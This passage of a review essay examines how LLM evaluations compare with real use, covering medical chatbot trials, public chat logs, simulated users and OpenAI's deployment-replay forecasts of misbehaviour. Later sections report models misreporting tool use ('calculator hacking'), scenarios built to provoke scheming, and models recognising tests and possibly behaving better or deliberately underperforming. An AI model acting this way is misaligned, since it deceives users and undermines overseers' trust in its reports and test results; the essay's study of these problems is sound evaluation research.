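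Because the assignment was random and the symptoms were real, this is strong evidence that asking questions improves a chatbot's diagnoses. It also means the poor results in Bean and colleagues' trial were partly due to the chatbots' design, which developers can change. In a separate comparison on 517 of the conversations, doctors who read the same transcripts produced less accurate lists of diagnoses than the chatbot, although they might have done better if they could have asked their own questions.

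The study didn't measure what users concluded or did after the chat, the stage at which more than half of the loss in the medical trial occurred. A correct list of five diagnoses may not help a user understand their illness. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Only about 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, and some had received it before the chat, so they may have described their illness in terms learned from a doctor.

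A smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 100 patients who had booked an urgent visit to a clinic in Boston. Up to five days before the visit, each patient described the problem to AMIE, which asked questions, summarised what it had understood and suggested possible diagnoses. The patient's doctor received the transcript. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions worked out the final diagnosis from the medical records.

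AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointment. The final diagnosis was in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. Doctors who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but rated the human doctors' treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

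Some of this agreement may have arisen because the patients' doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed that diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, for the 46 whose diagnosis did rest on a test, so influence on the doctors can't explain most of the agreement.

The study was also cautious about whom it included and what it let AMIE do. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, patients needed a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded mental health problems and pregnancy. A doctor watched every chat, ready to stop it, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but that is too few chats to rule out a true stoppage rate of up to about 3%.

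### Users with medical training

Trials with trained users have found clear benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students, most in about their eighth semester. Students with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the LLM users diagnosed it correctly and nobody in the control group did.

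These students also worked from written cases, so acting out a case can't by itself explain why the members of the public did so badly. The students probably knew which findings to pass on and could tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one. The choice of cases may matter as much as the training, because Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that people could look up on the NHS website, and an LLM has more to add when its user would never have thought of the disease.

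Results for doctors are similar but less dramatic. Doctors may not get everything out of a model that it can do alone, but they still gain from using it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. Reviews from the same year found that doctors with an LLM were more accurate on average than doctors without one, though the size of the benefit varied and many of the studies had a high risk of bias.

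### What newer trials could settle

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned members of the public to use either a current LLM or their usual sources and then scored their decisions. Some of the closest studies score only the chatbot's reply or the user's opinion of it, so they don't show whether people would have made better decisions. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) found that LLMs generally gave moderately to highly accurate replies to everyday health questions from non-experts. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for more context to one that didn't, and found it more helpful.

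*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies of tools that patients use before they contact a clinic, and all four tools used fixed rules rather than machine learning. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that neither written cases nor patients already at a clinic are adequate for testing such tools. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record symptoms as they arise at home, along with any care they then use. This would be slow, since most participants would be well most of the time, but it would include the many people whose symptoms never take them to a doctor.

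Two registered trials should at least show whether the 2024 results still hold. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, but its results don't seem to be out yet. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which was recruiting in 2026, compares a standard chatbot with a more structured one designed to address users' incomplete descriptions of symptoms and their difficulty interpreting the advice.

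## Records of real conversations with deployed chatbots

The people who told SymptomAI or AMIE about their own symptoms had a real need, but they had also joined a study. A chatbot's logs, the service's records of its conversations, come from people who opened it for their own reasons and could stop whenever they liked. Logs can therefore show what users ask for and how they word it, which the designer of a scripted test has to guess. But the people in a log may differ a lot from the people another system is meant to serve, and the two public collections of logs that researchers often use have unusual users.

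### Who is in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish them. From April 2023 to May 2024, anyone could use the chatbot without opening an account, through a page on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Visitors had to accept terms on data collection and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish what they typed. The released collection contains about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

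*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations gathered between April and August 2023 from a free website where people could chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side. The site's terms of use allowed publication. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default, and fewer than 1% were with GPT-4.

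Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users probably worked in or around IT, because of where the researchers hosted the page. They also think users of certain Reddit forums were over-represented, because people had shared the link there. Anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own name. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. The collection presumably contains too few conversations from people who had something private to discuss, or whose employers wouldn't let them paste in a work document.

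The users' motives are also a problem in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. Someone who enters a riddle to see which of two models gets it right has their own goal, but it is a tester's goal, and they probably already know the answer. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts that may have come from scripts.

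A later and larger release of WildChat has a similar fault, with huge spikes in activity that don't look like conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) avoided most of them by using only the data from before September 2024. Researchers therefore need to clean even logs of real use before they can learn much about people from them.

### What people ask for and what benchmarks test

Companies have much better data on their own users. The working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, co-written by the economist David Deming, analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to a summary from Harvard, LLMs sorted the messages into categories, and no one on the research team saw their content. Practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with schoolwork, made up about 29% of messages, according to the United Nations University. Tutoring alone accounted for about 10%. The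 share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. Programming accounted for only 4.2%.

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) argues that both benchmarks and public collections of prompts over-represent the work of software developers. This seems right for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where most questions in a large sample concerned coding and software. It is less clear for WildChat, where only 6.7% of a sample of English conversations opened with a coding request, while 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or help with writing. Some of these writing requests were also unusual. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct cluster of requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

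The three sources categorized their data differently, so small differences between these shares mean little. But three of the six tasks that Laban and colleagues split into pieces involved writing code, far above programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages. That 4.2% understates how much people use LLMs for programming in general, because many programmers now use separate coding tools. The gap is still a reason not to treat an average over the six tasks as an estimate for ordinary ChatGPT users.

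Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared questions people had asked chatbots with those in ClimaQA, a benchmark whose questions LLMs had generated from textbooks. The user questions included 3,037 about climate from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 3,033 that members of the French public had put to a specialised climate chatbot. An LLM labelled every question by topic, what the user wanted and the form of answer expected.

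Looking up facts made up about 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 percentage points more than its share of real users' requests. Real users more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. The benchmark also concentrated on atmospheric science and almost ignored climate policy and the switch to clean energy. This choice of topics doesn't explain the other differences, because even among questions about atmospheric science, real users wanted different things from what the benchmark tested, and they expected paragraphs or lists where the benchmark required a short value or a multiple-choice answer.

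ClimaQA tests graduate-level science, so its designers may never have meant it to represent the public's questions. The comparison shows that a high ClimaQA score is little evidence that a model can handle the requests the public most often makes. Liu, Xie and Jiang didn't score any models on the two sets of questions, so the comparison doesn't show that using ClimaQA scores to choose a model would lead to the wrong choice.

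### Seven simulated users and a thousand real conversations

Researchers can also compare simulated users with the real users in logs. Unlike the people in the τ-bench comparisons, who played customers, people in logs were pursuing their own aims. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user sent at least four messages about one task. The tasks came from 16 areas, including health, travel, job applications and songwriting.

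An LLM summarised each user's task in fewer than 20 words (for example, creating a CV for an accounts assistant). Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. One was UserLM, a model trained on logs to write users' messages. The other six were made by giving three general-purpose LLMs two prompts each. One prompt told the model to be "a human user", and the other gave it a character to suit the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The prompts for all six mentioned that people make typos, dislike typing and rarely give all the information at the start.

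Liu and colleagues compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, personal details, knowledge and errors. The table shows some of the simplest measures. The error rate comes from an automatic grammar checker.

| User | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
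| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3, "human user" | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3, character | 5.2 | 412 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, "human user" | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, character | 6.3 | 524 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, "human user" | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, character | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |

Real users wrote about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 with a character wrote about 300. GPT-5.2 without a character made errors about as often as people did, so an LLM can follow an instruction to make typos and still write more than four times as much as a person. The number of messages is less informative because the researchers made the simulated users continue for at least four messages and stopped them after ten.

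The simulated users also revealed far more about themselves, often mentioning invented relationships, past events and plans. Giving them a character made this worse. The paper's measure of how far their personal details differed from real users', where 0 means no difference, rose from 49.6 to 77.7 for GPT-4o-mini and from 58.0 to 91.5 for GPT-5.2. In *SimulatorArena*, by contrast, profiles made simulated ratings more accurate. Its profiles described real participants, whereas an LLM invented the characters here, and a model with an invented character seems to use it even when it doesn't need to.

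The general-purpose LLMs simulating users praised the chatbot much more than real users did. A chatbot talking to these simulated users gets little practice at handling complaints, or at continuing when the user gives no feedback. However, the real users had talked mainly to Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and other models from 2023 or early 2024, while the simulated users talked to GPT-4o-mini, so some of the extra praise may reflect better replies.

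Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluations with simulated users could be too optimistic. That fits the higher success rates with simulated customers on τ-bench, but their study didn't measure whether the chatbot completed the tasks.

### A model trained to play the user

UserLM came closest to real users on most of the measures. *Flipping the Dialogue*, which describes the model, starts from the observation that LLMs such as GPT-4o are trained to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly for imitating impatient customers. UserLM is a small model trained on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the user's next message instead of the chatbot's. For each conversation, GPT-4o first wrote a general summary of what the user wanted. UserLM learned to continue from that summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when a user would leave.

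A program that detects AI-generated text gave UserLM's messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and at most about 3% for those of prompted LLMs. UserLM was also more likely than GPT-4o to keep to its original question when a chatbot failed to answer it and suggested a different subject (95% of the time, compared with 71%).

When UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in 65 mathematics and programming tasks, the success rate of the chatbot, also GPT-4o, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The paper presents the lower figure as more realistic. It may be, but UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and a chatbot can't solve a problem if the user leaves out a necessary number. UserLM also often added requirements that weren't in the tasks, such as naming a function "rabbit". Nobody gave these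 65 tasks to people, so we don't know which success rate is closer to the one real users would get.

The comparison by Liu and colleagues also favors UserLM in two ways. Some of the 1,000 conversations came from WildChat, on which UserLM had trained, so we can't rule out that familiarity accounts for half or more of its advantage. The researchers also followed its developers' advice and rejected any message longer than 25 words, which prevented it from writing 300 words at a time. Even so, UserLM wrote too little overall, and its job applications left out the clients and colleagues that real applicants mention.

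UserLM nevertheless did badly at playing customers in τ-bench, partly because the summaries it was trained on were designed to leave out details, while τ-bench's instructions are full of them. If UserLM plays Mei Davis and doesn't ask about the pet bed, its message may look exactly like a real customer's, but the agent will fail the task.

"Realism" in a simulated user therefore covers at least two abilities: writing as users typically write, and keeping track of a particular need and acting on it. A simulator can have one without the other, so a single realism score would not show which simulator suits a given test. A developer testing whether an agent understands short, vague messages might reasonably choose UserLM, while one testing whether the agent follows a refund policy should choose a simulator that can keep the facts straight.

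### Replaying a recorded conversation with a new model

Besides using logs for simulation, researchers can give users' actual messages to a new system. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 WildChat conversations for WildBench, which *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) describes as an automated benchmark of challenging queries from real users. Zheng and colleagues chose 200 difficult prompts from their site for a test, Arena-Hard-200. They looked for prompts that need several skills at once, such as a request to explain gravity to a ten-year-old with a simple example.

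Choosing hard prompts makes it easier to tell good models apart. But the test no longer has the same mix of requests as the log, so its scores don't estimate how often a model would satisfy the people who used the site.

OpenAI has tried keeping the mix. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. The method works as follows:

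1. Pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Delete the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply.
3. Have LLMs search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the familiar ones.
4. After release, count the same things in real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

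Suppose someone asked ChatGPT about two phone contracts and then asked which is cheaper over two years. The replay keeps the opening exchange and the follow-up question, and the new model answers the follow-up. If the model claims to have checked a price it never looked up, that counts as lying about its tools.

The fourth step, checking a test's predictions against what happened with real users, is rare in this field. Replay could be compared with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" in 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Those prompts also came from real conversations, but OpenAI had selected them because they had caused trouble before. Real wording alone was therefore not enough, and the random sampling that Brunswik asked for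 seems to explain why replay predicted better.

The forecasts of actual rates were more mixed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

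The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, not to changes in what users typed, which suggests that a test needs realistic tools as well as realistic users. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. For privacy and technical reasons, the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who had refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also measured misbehaviour rather than usefulness, and a reply can be honest and harmless without helping the user.

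### Old public logs as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This is a hard test because the conversations were two to three years old, two thirds had no more than two user messages, and about 3% contained only a greeting.

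On average, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones, though individual predictions could be off by a factor of ten. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked five OpenAI models on each kind of misbehaviour. The correlation between the WildChat ranking and the ranking in real use averaged 0.57, so rankings from the old logs were informative but could easily have two similar models in the wrong order. Predictions were much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, which were rare in 2023.

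Their most surprising result was how closely a ranking of models based on real users' prompts matched one from an artificial test. They replayed WildChat prompts with models from four companies and had an LLM judge how often each model misbehaved. They then compared the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.97.

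This is some evidence that artificial conversations can rank models as real ones do. But newer models tended to do better on both tests, and a shared trend can produce a high correlation even if the tests disagree about models of the same age. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly measure general quality. They also had no records of real use for the other companies' models to check either ranking against.

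### Whether models recognise a test

Current LLMs can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. If a test changes a model's behavior in this way, its score wouldn't predict performance in real use, even if the questions were perfectly chosen. Williams and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each was ordinary use or an evaluation.

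| Material | Share that GPT-5.2 classed as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Six groups of traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |

The replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as the real ones were, unsurprisingly, since everything in them except the last reply was real. The traditional evaluations often had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people doing school assignments or trying out what ChatGPT could do.

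Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In real conversations, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that someone might be testing its conduct only 0.018% of the time. The figure was 0.007% in replayed conversations and 26.8% in invented scenarios designed to tempt models into scheming. Recognition is a serious threat to the results from those scenarios. It matters less for a mathematics exam, because behaving well can't make a model better at mathematics, although a model that knows it is sitting an exam could try harder or deliberately do worse.

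The six groups included coding tasks and exam questions but no simulated customer-service conversations, so the results don't show how often an agent would recognize that a τ-bench customer is simulated. An agent might well be able to tell from the customer's long, polite messages.

### What happens after the recording ends

A replay usually stops after one new reply, because the recorded user can't react to it. Scoring on a fixed history has the same weakness, which affects some good replies more than bad ones. If the old model guessed what was wrong with a user's knee and the new model asks where it hurts, the recording has no answer. SymptomAI's advantage came from asking such questions over several turns, so a one-reply replay couldn't have measured it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts, but solving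 a problem often takes several replies, whereas a lie about using a tool can occur in one.

Even a complete log rarely shows whether the user's problem was solved. Most people leave without comment, and the log looks the same whether they got what they needed, gave up or believed a wrong answer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) approached the problem by annotating 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Annotators can spot a wrong answer or a misunderstood request, but they can't see what happened afterwards, such as whether the user passed an exam or took the wrong medicine.

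*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* builds its test from follow-up messages in which users reveal what they had wanted. For example, a user who writes "shorter, and don't mention the price" shows that a good first reply would have been shorter and left out the price. This method can't cover people who left without complaining, who may have been the most satisfied users or the least.

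Finding out what happened after a conversation would mean asking users later, as the *MonitrLLM* pilot did with its 26 students and SymptomAI did when it collected diagnoses. Such follow-up is hard to combine with the privacy protections that make it possible to publish conversations. WildChat removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and links, and disguised IP addresses, so a researcher who finds doubtful medical advice in the collection has no way to ask the person whether they followed it.
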